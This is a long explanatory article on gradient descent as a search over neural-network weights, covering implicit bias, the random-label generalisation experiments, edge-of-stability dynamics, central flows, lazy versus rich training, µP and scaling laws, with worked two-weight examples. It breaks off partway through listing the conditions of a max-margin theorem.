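# Gradient descent as a search procedure: what is understood about its solutions and what is not

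## What gradient descent does, and what it leaves unexplained

Gradient descent is the procedure that trains almost every modern neural network. It starts with random numbers, measures how badly the network performs with them, changes each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. After enough repetitions of this one-line rule, the network can label photographs or write a sonnet, but in most cases nobody can explain how its numbers make this possible.

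A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by a table of adjustable numbers, adds up the results and applies a simple operation, commonly the ReLU, which replaces every negative value with zero. The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, or parameters. Engineers choose the arrangement of the layers by hand, but they cannot choose the weights that way because large language models have billions or even trillions of them and, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains, researchers have no idea how to pick good values in advance.

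To improve the weights one needs a score. The loss is a number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. For an image classifier it is high when the network gives a low probability to the correct label; for a language model, when it gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next. Since the data stay the same throughout, the loss depends only on the weights. Raise one weight a little and the loss rises or falls a little. The gradient is the list of all these sensitivities, one per weight, and ordinary calculus delivers the whole list for a few times the cost of running the network once. The update rule is then

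new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

or, in symbols, w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)). The learning rate η is a small positive number that the engineer sets. The minus sign is there because the gradient points uphill.

In practice, people use variants of gradient descent. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a random subset of the data at each step (*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, 2018), which makes each step faster to compute but noisier. Adam also keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and their squares, and uses them to set a separate step size for each weight. Muon, a newer variant, rescales the step for a whole table of weights at once. Why Adam and Muon do better than plain SGD on large language models is still an open question, according to the survey *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*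 (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026).

### In what sense this is a search

SE Gyges writes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that "gradient descent functions as a search algorithm," and the description fits well. The candidates are settings of the weights, and the loss scores each one. The procedure moves from the current candidate to a nearby one with a better score, and repeats this until the score stops improving or the engineer stops it.

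What distinguishes it from other searches is how little information goes into each move. The gradient describes the slope of the loss at the current setting and nothing else. It holds no information about how low the loss might be somewhere else, or about what lies a long stride away. (How long a stride is safe depends on the curvature of the loss, or sharpness.)

The most obvious alternative to gradient descent is to try every combination of weights. If each weight can take only ten values, two weights give a hundred combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. For a small image classifier with 1,649,402 weights, the number of combinations is a 1 followed by 1,649,402 zeros, which is far too many to check. Gradient descent avoids trying them all because a single gradient gives the direction to move every weight.

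Gradient descent computes the direction of each change it makes, so one popular description of it is slightly inaccurate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe "a simple optimizer tweaking a hundred billion numbers by trial and error" in *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book warning against building superhuman AI. "Trial and error" suggests that the optimiser makes random changes and keeps the lucky ones. But they are right that no engineer chooses where the search ends up.

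### A network with two weights

The smallest useful example is a model with two weights, a and b, that computes f(x) = a·b·x. Its only training example has input x = 1 and target 2, and the loss is ½(ab − 2)². The loss is zero whenever ab = 2, so the solutions (a, b) include (1, 2), (2, 1), (4, 0.5) and (−1, −2). In the (a, b) plane, the solutions form the two branches of a hyperbola.

The gradient has two entries, (ab − 2)·b for the weight a and (ab − 2)·a for the weight b. Start the search at a = 0.5 and b = 0.1. Then ab − 2 is −1.95, and the entries are −0.195 and −0.975. With a learning rate of 0.1 the first step gives

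a = 0.5 + 0.0195 = 0.5195

b = 0.1 + 0.0975 = 0.1975

and the loss falls from about 1.90 to 1.80. After ten steps ab is about 1.43, and by the twentieth it is within a hundredth of 2.

Min, Tarmoun and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks*, show exactly where on the hyperbola the search ends when the steps are infinitely small. Along such a path, a² and b² both grow at the rate 2ab(2 − ab), so the difference a² − b² stays at its starting value, here 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. The only point with positive weights where ab = 2 and a² − b² = 0.24 is roughly (1.46, 1.37). With actual steps of 0.1, the difference shrinks to about 0.19, and the search ends near (1.45, 1.38).

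Other starting points lead elsewhere. From (3, 0), very small steps end near (3.07, 0.65). From (0, 0), the search never moves, because it uses only local information and both entries of the gradient are zero there. The loss at that point is 2, and better settings are easy to find from the formula.

The loss is the same at (1.46, 1.37) and (4, 0.5), so it cannot explain why the search ends at one and not the other. The starting point and the update rule together determine where it ends. Researchers use the term "implicit bias" for a preference like this, which comes from the training procedure and not from any term in the loss.

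In this network the preference has no practical effect, because every point on the hyperbola gives the same function, f(x) = 2x, at every x, not only at x = 1. The parameter-function map, which takes a setting of the weights to the function the network computes, sends the whole curve of solutions to this one function. Large networks have much more of this redundancy. In a network with ReLUs, one can multiply all the weights going into a neuron by ten and divide all the weights coming out of it by ten, or swap two neurons in a layer along with their connections, without changing any output. Simon and colleagues connect such symmetries to conserved quantities like a² − b². In a network that allows this kind of rescaling, certain combinations of weights stay constant under infinitely small steps, and SGD changes them only weakly and in predictable ways.

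### More weights than the data can settle

If we add a third weight, c, the network computes abx + c. With the same single training example, any setting where ab + c = 2 has zero loss. The functions 2x, x + 1 and the constant 2 all fit perfectly, so the training example can't determine which to choose, even though they give 6, 4 and 2 at x = 3.

Large networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more weights than they need to fit the training data, so many different solutions fit. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) uses the rougher but handier test of whether a network has many more parameters than training examples. Such networks often do well on data outside the training set, which is called generalisation, even though the conventional expectation is that they will fit their examples and do badly on anything new.

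In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained several networks in the normal way on CIFAR10, a standard set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. They then replaced every training label with a random one, so that a photograph of a frog might be labelled "truck", and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The labels now had no relation to the images, but the networks still fitted them almost perfectly. Training took longer only by a small constant factor, though the researchers had expected it to stall or at least slow down greatly.

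The table gives the share of images that each network labelled correctly, without any of the usual devices against overfitting. Chance is 10%.

| Network | Weights | Real labels: training | Real labels: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
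| Three hidden layers of 512 neurons | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 neurons | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Zhang and colleagues reported in their slides for a 2017 conference talk that the network with one hidden layer had 24 weights per training image, AlexNet had 28, Inception had 33, and the Wide ResNet, another common design, had 179. A larger Inception network also fit random labels on bigger images, reaching 95.20% training accuracy on ImageNet, which has over a million images in a thousand classes.

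They also proved that a two-layer ReLU network needs only 2n + d weights to memorise any labels on n examples of d numbers each. The proof projects the examples onto a line so that each lands at a different point. The network has one neuron per example, with a threshold just below that example's point, so the neuron outputs zero for every example lower on the line. The lowest example therefore activates only its own neuron, and we choose that neuron's output weight to give the right label. The next example activates two neurons. The lower neuron's output weight is already set, so we choose the other's to make up the difference. Repeating this step up the line gives every example the right label.

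It follows that useless solutions exist alongside the good ones. For all 60,000 CIFAR10 images, each cropped to 2,352 numbers, the theorem's two-layer network needs 122,352 weights, less than a tenth of what the small Inception has. Some setting of those weights labels every training image correctly and every test image wrongly. The theorem covers only that two-layer design, but a network that can memorise 50,000 random labels very probably has equally bad solutions, and gradient descent did not end at one of them when the network was trained on the real labels.

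The result undercuts the textbook explanation of why learning works. In that explanation, a family of functions generalises because it is too simple to fit noise, so a good fit is evidence of a real pattern. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that if the family were simple, the unavoidable failure on random labels would already appear in training as a poor fit. But the networks fit the random labels in training, so the family is not simple, even counting only the functions that training can reach, and the networks still generalise on natural data.

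Zhang and colleagues tested whether networks generalise because of the devices that engineers add against overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights or random crops of the training images. Without these devices, the small Inception's test accuracy fell only modestly, from 89.05% to 85.75%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 18 percentage points, to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. They concluded that such devices help but are neither necessary nor sufficient for generalisation.

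In another version of the experiment, they randomised only some of the labels. The networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A single network had evidently both learned whatever pattern remained and memorised the exceptions, which makes it hard to divide networks neatly into those that learn and those that memorise.

All this is now ten years old and has prompted a great deal of research. In 2022, *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* still found no satisfactory explanation of generalization. In 2026, Simon and colleagues were more hopeful about theory in general, but they listed as an open question whether trained networks minimise some precise notion of complexity, and if so, which one.

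### Knowing the rule without knowing the result

According to Gyges, people understand the mathematics of the network, the training rule and the objective, because someone had to write them as code, but they do not deeply understand what training leaves in the weights. For example, a language model will write a poem about bees if asked, but no one can use the training code to work out beforehand what the poem will be, or afterwards identify the numbers that produced it and explain how they did so.

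Yudkowsky and Soares make the same distinction. They write in the If Anyone Builds It supplement that the readable code is the machinery that grows the AI, not the AI itself. They think this explains why people often talk past one another. An engineer who is told that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI may hear a claim that nobody knows how to train one, which is plainly false. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, they contrast these AIs with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue was also full of numbers, but its builders could have explained what each one meant and predicted roughly what would happen if they changed it.

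The two accounts agree on the facts but disagree about how much they matter. Gyges compares neural networks to medicines whose molecular action nobody fully understands. People use them because they work, and not understanding them causes the most trouble in research, where it is hard to verify that a model will do what one wants. Yudkowsky and Soares find this lack of understanding alarming, because engineers who do not understand a system have much less power to shape its behaviour.

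A common shorthand for this is that AI systems are "grown, not crafted", a wording that You On AI's *Grown, Not Crafted* links to Soares. Variants are common. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, credits his co-founder Chris Olah with the phrase "grown more than they are built". Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* explains that developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener sets water, light and a trellis, and the mechanisms emerge from these. Josh Batson, also at Anthropic, uses nearly the same words in TechSpot. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard told Quanta Magazine that one can water and weed a tomato plant and still have no idea how it works.

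Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, thinks that comparing language models to things that are grown quickly conveys how people can create something they do not understand, but not what they fail to understand or why. He prefers to say that engineers know what a language model is trained to do and how, but often not why it becomes able to do other things or how it does them.

The comparison is also weak because a plant's workings are physically hard to get at, whereas anyone who has a network's weights can print all of them, record every intermediate value as the network runs, change any number and run it again. Simon and colleagues emphasize that nothing about the learning process is hidden, and write that the central challenge is "not *opacity*, but *complexity*". The architecture, data, objective and update rule are all in the open, but they interact through an enormous number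 of coupled, non-linear quantities, and the data themselves are hard to describe simply. Amodei calls the same systems opaque, but the disagreement is mostly over the word, which he uses to mean that people cannot explain what they see. Simon and colleagues' version is more useful for research because it implies that researchers need better theory and analysis and don't have to wait for some missing measurement.

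### Four separate questions

"Nobody understands neural networks" can refer to how the search moves, how low the loss will go, which kind of solution comes out, or how a given solution works. All four questions have complete answers for the two-weight network, but for a large network some are much better understood than others.

The update rule determines each step of gradient descent, but knowing the rule doesn't necessarily let anyone predict the path over a million steps. Researchers have, however, found regularities in coarse quantities such as sharpness.

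Researchers can forecast the final loss better than other outcomes of training. Simon and colleagues report that, within one family of architectures, the loss follows a power law in the amount of computation, the amount of data and the size of the network, so researchers can predict the loss of larger networks from measurements on small ones. Nobody can yet reliably derive the exponents in advance for realistic networks. Even a correct forecast of the loss would not determine which of the many functions with that loss the network computes.

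The random-label experiment showed that this choice among functions needs explaining. Zhang and colleagues observed that optimisation stayed easy even when the resulting network was useless on new data, and inferred that the reasons low loss is easy to reach cannot also explain why networks generalise. The leading explanation is a bias towards simple functions, which researchers have characterised exactly only in special cases.

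Explaining how a trained network works would not explain why training produced it, or vice versa. A researcher who studies the training of language models told Quanta Magazine (2025) that most interpretability work tries to find out how a model works, usually by looking inside it after training, whereas she tries to find out why it works that way. A complete diagram of the steps a particular network takes to add two numbers would not explain why training arrived at them, and a researcher could not work out those steps from a proof alone that training favours simple functions.

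## How the search moves through weight space

Gradient descent on the two-weight network of the last section settled smoothly at a solution because its steps were small. Larger steps can overshoot, and whether the search recovers depends on how sharply the loss curves.

### When a step is too long

Take a single weight x and the loss L(x) = ½Sx². The lowest point is x = 0, and S is the curvature: a large S makes a narrow valley with steep sides. The gradient is Sx, so one step of gradient descent gives

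new x = x − ηSx = (1 − ηS)x

Every step multiplies x by 1 − ηS. Suppose the learning rate η is 0.1. If S is 5, the multiplier is 0.5 and x halves each time. If S is 15, the multiplier is −0.5, so each step overshoots the bottom and lands on the other side, but half as far away, so the search still settles. If S is 25, the multiplier is −1.5. Starting from x = 1, the search goes to −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4, and the loss more than doubles at every step. The distance shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1. For positive S, this means S must be below 2/η, which is 20 here.

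With many weights, the curvature is a table of second derivatives called the Hessian matrix. On a quadratic loss, the search moves independently along a set of perpendicular directions in weight space (the eigenvectors of the Hessian), each with its own curvature (its eigenvalue). Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate this with a bowl whose curvature is 20 in one direction and 1 in the other. At η = 0.09 the limit is 22.2, and the search reaches the bottom. At η = 0.11 the limit is 18.2, and the search diverges along the steep direction while still converging along the shallow one. One direction over the limit is enough to make the search diverge, so researchers track the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness.

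At a solution of the a·b·x network, changing a and b by small amounts p and q changes ab by about bp + aq, so the loss becomes roughly ½(bp + aq)². This is zero for a move along the curve of solutions and rises fastest for a move straight across it, in the direction (b, a), where the curvature is a² + b².

The learning rate affects the speed of the search and also rules out some solutions. When η is 0.3, the limit is 6.67. The solution (1.46, 1.37) has sharpness 4.01 and a multiplier of −0.20, so a small displacement shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. The solution (2.5, 0.8) has sharpness 6.89 and a multiplier of −1.07, so a small displacement grows by 7% a step. The loss is zero at both, but the search can't settle at the second unless it lands exactly on it. Among solutions with positive weights, it can settle only where a is between about 0.82 and 2.45. At η = 0.1 that range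 widens to between 0.45 and 4.45, and above η = 0.5 no solution is stable, because a² + b² is never less than 4 when ab = 2.

### The edge of stability

In 2021 Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness during training, and their results differed from what traditional theory suggests. In that theory, the sharpness stays under 2/η throughout successful training and every step lowers the loss.

They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes the gradient from the whole training set at every step, so there is no sampling noise. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and learned to classify 5,000 images from CIFAR-10. With a very small learning rate, its sharpness dipped briefly at the start and then rose for almost all of training, which they call progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, the sharpness climbed to the limit of 200, and the weights then began to swing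 back and forth along the steepest direction, further each time, just as on a quadratic. The swings were at first too small to noticeably affect the loss, but about 215 steps later it spiked.

The loss then came back down and kept falling over the long run, though with many small rises, whereas on a quadratic it would have kept growing. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the sharpness hovered at or just above 2/η for the rest of training.

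The pattern held in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks, each trained with two losses. It also held in a transformer (the design behind large language models) trained to predict text, and in three standard image networks trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, sharpness typically falls at the end of training because the loss flattens as the network's predictions become more confident. Sharpness rises less in shallow or very wide networks and on easy tasks.

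A further experiment showed that the learning rate was limiting the sharpness. They trained at η = 2/200 until the sharpness levelled off at 200 and then cut η to 2/300. The sharpness immediately started to climb again and stopped at 300.

Tiny steps would avoid the edge, but training would take many more of them. For an image network called VGG, the researchers approximated gradient flow, the path of infinitely small steps, and the sharpness along it rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. Staying stable at that peak would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas the same network finished training in 329 steps at η = 0.16. So for these standard networks any reasonable learning rate leads to the edge, and theorems that assume the loss falls at every step do not describe how these networks train.

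### Why the search does not fly apart

Alex Damian and colleagues found the mechanism that prevents divergence, and Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, give a short derivation of it. Picture the search bouncing between the walls of a valley. Let w̄ be the point on the valley floor midway between the bounces, u the direction straight across, and x the current distance from the floor. The gradient where the search actually stands is then approximately

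∇L(w̄) + xSu + ½x²∇S

The term ∇L(w̄) is the ordinary slope along the valley floor. The term xSu drives the bouncing, but it averages out over a few steps because x keeps changing sign. The term ½x²∇S adds up over those steps because x² is positive on both walls. ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness increases fastest, and gradient descent moves against the gradient, so every step includes a small move towards lower sharpness.

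A quadratic has the same curvature everywhere, so ∇S is zero and this term disappears. This is why the term is absent from the traditional analysis and appears only when the loss is expanded to third order.

When only one direction is steep enough to be unstable, the process is cyclical. Sharpness rises slowly above 2/η, and the swings start to grow. They push the weights towards flatter ground in proportion to the square of their size, so the push is negligible at first, then suddenly strong enough to bring sharpness back below 2/η. The swings then die down and progressive sharpening resumes. Damian and colleagues call this self-stabilisation.

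The two-weight network shows a single round of this process. Each step of the update rule multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²(ab − 2)². This difference would stay constant under infinitely small steps, but with finite steps it shrinks whenever ab differs from 2. As it shrinks, the weights become closer to equal and the solutions within reach become less sharp.

A search with η = 0.3 that starts at (2.6, 0.8) begins close to solutions of sharpness 7.3. The product ab alternates between values above and below 2, missing by more each time, and the loss rises from 0.003 to 0.17 in fifteen steps. By then a² − b² has fallen from 6.12 to 5.25, just below 5.33, the value under which the solutions are stable. The swings in ab then shrink, and the search ends near (2.30, 0.87), where the sharpness is about 6.1.

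This end point is noticeably below the limit of 6.67, whereas deep networks typically finish very close to theirs. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, note that the larger gap is common in matrix factorisation, the family of problems that includes a·b·x. They constructed another simple function on which training does end just below 2/η and proved why, at least for starting points within a large region.

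### Following the average path

Tracking every swing is hopeless in most real cases. Several directions usually reach the limit together, their swings affect one another, and the result is often chaotic. Cohen and colleagues found that for most purposes nobody needs the individual swings. They average over them and describe the smooth path that remains, which they call a central flow. With one unstable direction it is

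dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

This is gradient flow with a penalty on sharpness. The strength of the penalty depends on σ², the average squared size of the swings, and the neat part of the derivation is how they find it. Measurements show that the sharpness stays near 2/η. Only one value of σ² makes the downward push from the swings exactly cancel the upward push from progressive sharpening, namely

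σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩ / ‖∇S‖²

where the brackets denote the dot product. As long as the sharpness is below the limit, σ² is zero and the path is ordinary gradient flow. At the limit, the formula amounts to deleting from the gradient whatever part would raise the sharpness and following the rest. A more general version allows any number of unstable directions.

The averaged path helps explain the jumpy loss curve. Cohen and colleagues proved that the loss along a central flow never rises. The rises seen during training come from measuring the loss on the valley walls, while the valley floor keeps descending. The formula also separates two effects of a higher learning rate η, which moves the search faster and confines it to a less sharp part of weight space.

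To test the theory, they ran gradient descent and its central flow from the same starting weights on six kinds of network, three trained on images from part of CIFAR-10 and three trained on sequences from an artificial sorting task. The central flow generally stayed close to gradient descent in weight space over long stretches of training, while plain gradient flow drifted away once the sharpness reached 2/η. The central flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve, the network's outputs and the size of the swings in each unstable direction. Theories in this field rarely predict the motion of a whole network numerically.

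The derivation of the central flow is informal, and the support for it is experimental. Its accuracy falls as the learning rate grows, and is generally worse with cross-entropy loss and in networks with ReLUs, whose sharp corners do not suit a method that relies on smooth curvature. Computing a central flow takes so much computation that the tests used only small networks. It is reasonable to expect the method to hold at larger scale, because the edge of stability also appears there, but this has not been tested.

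The biggest gap in this account is that it describes full-batch training, which engineers almost never use. Under SGD, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, and no formula predicts it from the learning rate and batch size. Large steps and small batches lead to flatter regions, so something similar to the full-batch behavior seems to happen. But because SGD chooses examples at random, there may be no single smooth path for it to oscillate around.

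### Why poor minima rarely stop the search

Gradient descent uses only local information, so it can get stuck wherever the gradient is zero. Zhang and colleagues' success in fitting random labels is good evidence that poor local minima are not the main difficulty in training big networks. These are points where the loss is far above that of the best solution but increases in every direction. Researchers once feared that a big network's loss would be full of them.

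One reason is that a point with zero gradient need not be a minimum. The point (0, 0), where the search on the a·b·x network gets stuck, is a saddle. The loss falls if both weights move away from zero with the same sign and rises if they do so with opposite signs. With small steps, the search ends at (0, 0) only if it starts exactly on the line a = −b, and a random start will practically never be on that line. This network also has no poor minima, because every other point with zero gradient is a perfect solution.

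A flat point can trap the search only if the loss does not fall in any direction from it, and a large network has a huge number of directions. If a coin toss decided whether each direction curved up or down, a flat point with 100 directions would have less than one chance in 10³⁰ of being a minimum. Real curvatures are not independent coin tosses, so this calculation only illustrates the argument. The case is firmer for deep linear networks, which have no ReLUs or other nonlinear functions between layers. Simon and colleagues describe the loss landscapes of these networks as dominated by saddle points.

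Overparameterisation also helps the search. Fitting n training examples imposes roughly n conditions on the weights. If there are far more weights than conditions, the solutions usually form one or more large connected surfaces, like the hyperbola of the two-weight network, and the search only has to reach one point on them. Nobody has turned these arguments into a general proof for the networks that people use in practice.

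None of this implies that training finds the best possible weights. With cross-entropy loss, there may be no best weights. If a classifier scores the correct one of two classes higher by a margin z, its loss on that example is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 0.127 at z = 2 and 0.007 at z = 5 but never reaches zero. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, training can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by making the network's outputs larger.

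Large language models are further from an optimum because engineers stop training them before the loss has settled. The forum post *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory* argues against the common inference that runs from different random starts must all be finding the optimum because they reach similar losses. If a network could learn 10,000 separate pieces of machinery, and each run learned each one with a probability of one half, nearly every run would learn between 4,900 and 5,100 of them. The losses would be similar even though no run would be close to learning all 10,000.

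The post also cites research on "lottery tickets", in which people find a small part of a trained network that performs well by itself, then retrain that part from fresh random weights. In the post's interpretation of the results, the retrained version does much worse, so gradient descent has missed settings that are known to exist. The argument is informal, and the post makes an exception for training loss in very overparameterised networks, where the search can get close to zero. Still, it plausibly explains similar losses without assuming that the weights are optimal.

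### Networks of infinite width

Theorists can say much more about training if they let the number of neurons in each layer grow without limit. Their results depend on a seemingly minor scaling factor.

Put n copies of the two-weight network side by side, give them random starting weights of about size 1, and combine their outputs as

f(x) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ)x / √n

Random terms partly cancel, so dividing by √n keeps the starting output at around size 1. To bring the output to 2x, training has to change the average product ab by only about 2/√n, which is 0.02 with 10,000 copies. Each weight hardly moves, but the output changes a lot because 10,000 small changes all push it in the same direction. People call this lazy training.

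If we divide by n instead, the starting output is close to zero and the average product has to reach 2, however many copies there are. The weights must therefore move by amounts comparable to their starting size. This is called rich training. In a full network in the lazy limit, the hidden layers respond to each input almost exactly as they did before training, whereas in the rich limit their responses change to reflect patterns in the data. Simon and colleagues compare this to bending a material, where a small force deforms it without altering its internal structure and a large force rearranges that structure.

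Networks of ordinary size behave similarly. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment by Chizat and colleagues in which a network with 200 neurons learns to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its neurons grew and gathered around the directions that the three neurons used. When they multiplied it by 30, the neurons barely moved, though the loss still fell.

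Lazy training is much the easier case to analyse. Since the weights stay near their starting values w₀, a straight-line approximation describes the network throughout training:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

This is linear in the weights. With a squared-error loss, the landscape is therefore a quadratic bowl, with no poor minima and no change in sharpness, and the analysis at the start of this section applies in full. (This fits the finding that sharpness rises less in wider networks.) Everything about training then depends on one formula, the neural tangent kernel

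K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; w₀)·∇f(x′; w₀)

which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. From the kernel and the structure of the data, theorists can predict how well the final network will generalise.

But these predictions often overstate how many examples a real network needs, because the network changes its features to suit the task. There is some evidence that fine-tuning, which means training an existing language model a little further, is close to lazy. Ordinary training from scratch is not close to lazy, and no one has an equally general solution for the rich case.

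The practical payoff has come from the rich limit. Engineers must choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate and the size of the starting weights, and they cannot afford to try many combinations on a huge model. Normally the best learning rate for a small model is wrong for a large one. Yang and Hu studied rules in which such settings vary as a power of the width, for example

η = η₀ × widthᶜ

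and worked out which exponents c keep training well-behaved at infinite width. If training neither stalls nor explodes, it ends up either lazy or rich, and the exponents for the rich case make up a recipe called the Maximal Update Parameterization, or µP. Under µP, one can tune η₀ on a narrow, cheap model and reuse it on a wide one. In experiments with transformers of different widths, the best learning rate dropped as the width increased under the standard recipe but stayed almost constant under µP.

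The theory does not fully explain this success, because it describes what happens as the width goes to infinity, and real models have finite width. For the method to be useful, the best settings must also stabilise quickly as the width grows, and researchers can only partly explain why they do.

### Predicting the loss

An infinitely wide network can fit every example in a fixed dataset, so theorists can't use that limit to work out how much a bigger model would help. Instead, they let the amount of data and the number of weights grow together, though the useful predictions first came from measurement.

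These are the power laws mentioned in the last section, which researchers call neural scaling laws. If the loss on new data is proportional to C^(−α), where C is the amount of computation, then every tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by the same factor. If α is 0.05, for instance, the factor is 0.89, so each tenfold increase reduces the loss by 11%. The relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so engineers can fit the line to results from small models and extend it to predict the loss of large ones.

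Researchers have offered several explanations for the exponents. The exponents may depend on how many dimensions the data effectively vary in, or on how common each skill or fact is, if a few are useful everywhere and many only rarely. Others attribute the laws to superposition, in which a few neurons store many overlapping features. According to Simon and colleagues, the architecture and the optimiser may also matter. They regard predicting the exponents in advance, which nobody can yet do reliably, as the decisive test of any explanation. The test is fair because several different explanations can account for a straight line after the fact.

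Even a perfect scaling law would predict only one number, the loss. A language model's loss is an average over an enormous number of predicted words, so a model that is slightly better at arithmetic and slightly worse at French can have the same loss as one with the opposite strengths.

### What the path leaves unexplained

There is a good theory of why the sharpness stops rising, but only a poor one of why it rises. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2021 that they did not know the cause. Theorists have since proved that progressive sharpening occurs in deep linear networks, but according to Simon and colleagues, a quantitative explanation for realistic networks is still missing. Central flows cannot provide one because they take the loss as given and do not use the fact that it comes from a neural network.

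Researchers also don't fully understand why Adam and Muon work better than plain SGD on language models. They can partly explain the success of RMSProp, a simpler relative of Adam that lacks its momentum, the running average of past gradients. Cohen and colleagues showed that RMSProp's oscillations lead it into flatter regions, where it can take larger steps. When they simulated its central flow with this effect switched off, the path went into sharper regions and the loss fell more slowly. This effect explains some of RMSProp's speed when training on full batches, but it explains little about Muon, and nobody knows how much it matters when training on small random batches.

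We can know how the search moves without knowing which function it will end with. At η = 0.3, the two-weight network can settle at (1.46, 1.37) but not at (2.5, 0.8), although both pairs of weights compute 2x. In larger networks, the excluded solutions may well compute different functions from the permitted ones, but we cannot work out from the stability condition alone how those functions would differ. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues explicitly declined to claim any connection between sharpness and generalisation.

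Simon and colleagues nevertheless think results like these are the beginnings of a science, which they name "learning mechanics" after the branches of physics. It would use solvable toy models, limits such as infinite width, and measured regularities such as the edge of stability to predict coarse, average properties of training. They want it to start from first principles and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. They list ten open problems, including the cause of progressive sharpening and the scaling exponents, and expect that such a theory can solve them within a decade.

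They also expect the theory to fail for many small or specially constructed networks, and they do not want it to describe everything. They think it will be too low-level to explain what a network's internal parts mean. They leave that to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the mechanisms of trained networks by examining them. They compare the theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology.

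*Quick Paper Review*, a response posted on a forum for AI safety research, finds the case for some such theory stronger than the case for its usefulness. The reviewer thinks the field has mostly explained things people already knew. The main exception is µP, but it could also be found by experiment or from a simple toy model. Engineers have told the reviewer that academic theory of this kind does not help them with large language models. The reviewer also objects to the word "theory" in the paper's title, arguing that learning mechanics offers "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network" and so could not be used to audit one.

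The two sides hardly disagree about scope, since Simon and colleagues themselves assign individual mechanisms to another field. The complaint about usefulness is harder to settle. The theory behind µP isn't worthless just because someone could have found µP by trial and error, but one clear practical success is weak support for such a confident title. A commenter on the review takes the field's small influence on the largest models as a sign that much of what needs explaining is probably in the data, since a fairly sophisticated theory of learning still explains so little about them. The reviewer replied that the random-label experiment had already shown in 2016 that a theory of generalisation must consider what the networks are asked to learn, if not the data themselves.

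## How the training path favours simple solutions

Every point on the hyperbola computes 2x, so the two-weight network makes the same predictions wherever on it the search ends. A preference among solutions matters only if the solutions disagree about new data, which can happen even with one equation in two unknowns.

### One equation in two unknowns

Take a model with two inputs that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example has input (1, 2) and target 5, so the weights fit perfectly whenever

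w₁ + 2w₂ = 5

The settings (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all satisfy this, but for the new input (1, 0) they predict 5, 3 and 1.

If the loss is ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², its gradient is the error, w₁ + 2w₂ − 5, multiplied by (1, 2). The direction (1, 2) stays fixed during training, so a search that starts from zero stays on the line through zero in that direction. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and converges to (1, 2), the only solution on the line.

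This is also the solution with the smallest norm, which is the distance of the weights from zero. Its norm is 2.24, against 3.16 for (3, 1) and 5 for (5, 0). In a linear model, the norm is the most that the output can change when the input moves by one unit, so gradient descent has found the flattest function that fits. It does so because it starts at zero and moves only in the direction set by the training example. The loss has no term that rewards flatness.

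*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) states the general result that when a linear model with a squared-error loss has more weights than its data can determine, gradient descent from zero converges to the solution of smallest norm. Momentum and random sampling of examples do not change this, but a different starting point does. From (3, 0), the search ends at (3.4, 0.8), the solution nearest to its starting point.

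### The widest margin

Classifiers need a different analysis because the weights can grow without bound under cross-entropy loss. But a linear classifier with two classes predicts from the sign of w·x, which depends only on the direction of w. Soudry and colleagues worked out which direction gradient descent converges to.

Their test data include the points (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5) in one class and the mirror images (−0.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, −0.5) in the other. Weights in the direction (1, 0) separate the classes, but two of the points are only 0.5 from the boundary. Weights in the direction (1, 1) put all four points 1.41 from the boundary. The distance from the boundary to the nearest point is the margin, and no other direction gives these points a larger margin.

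The theorem has four conditions:

- The model is linear, with no separate constant term.
- Some setting of the weights classifies every training example correctly.
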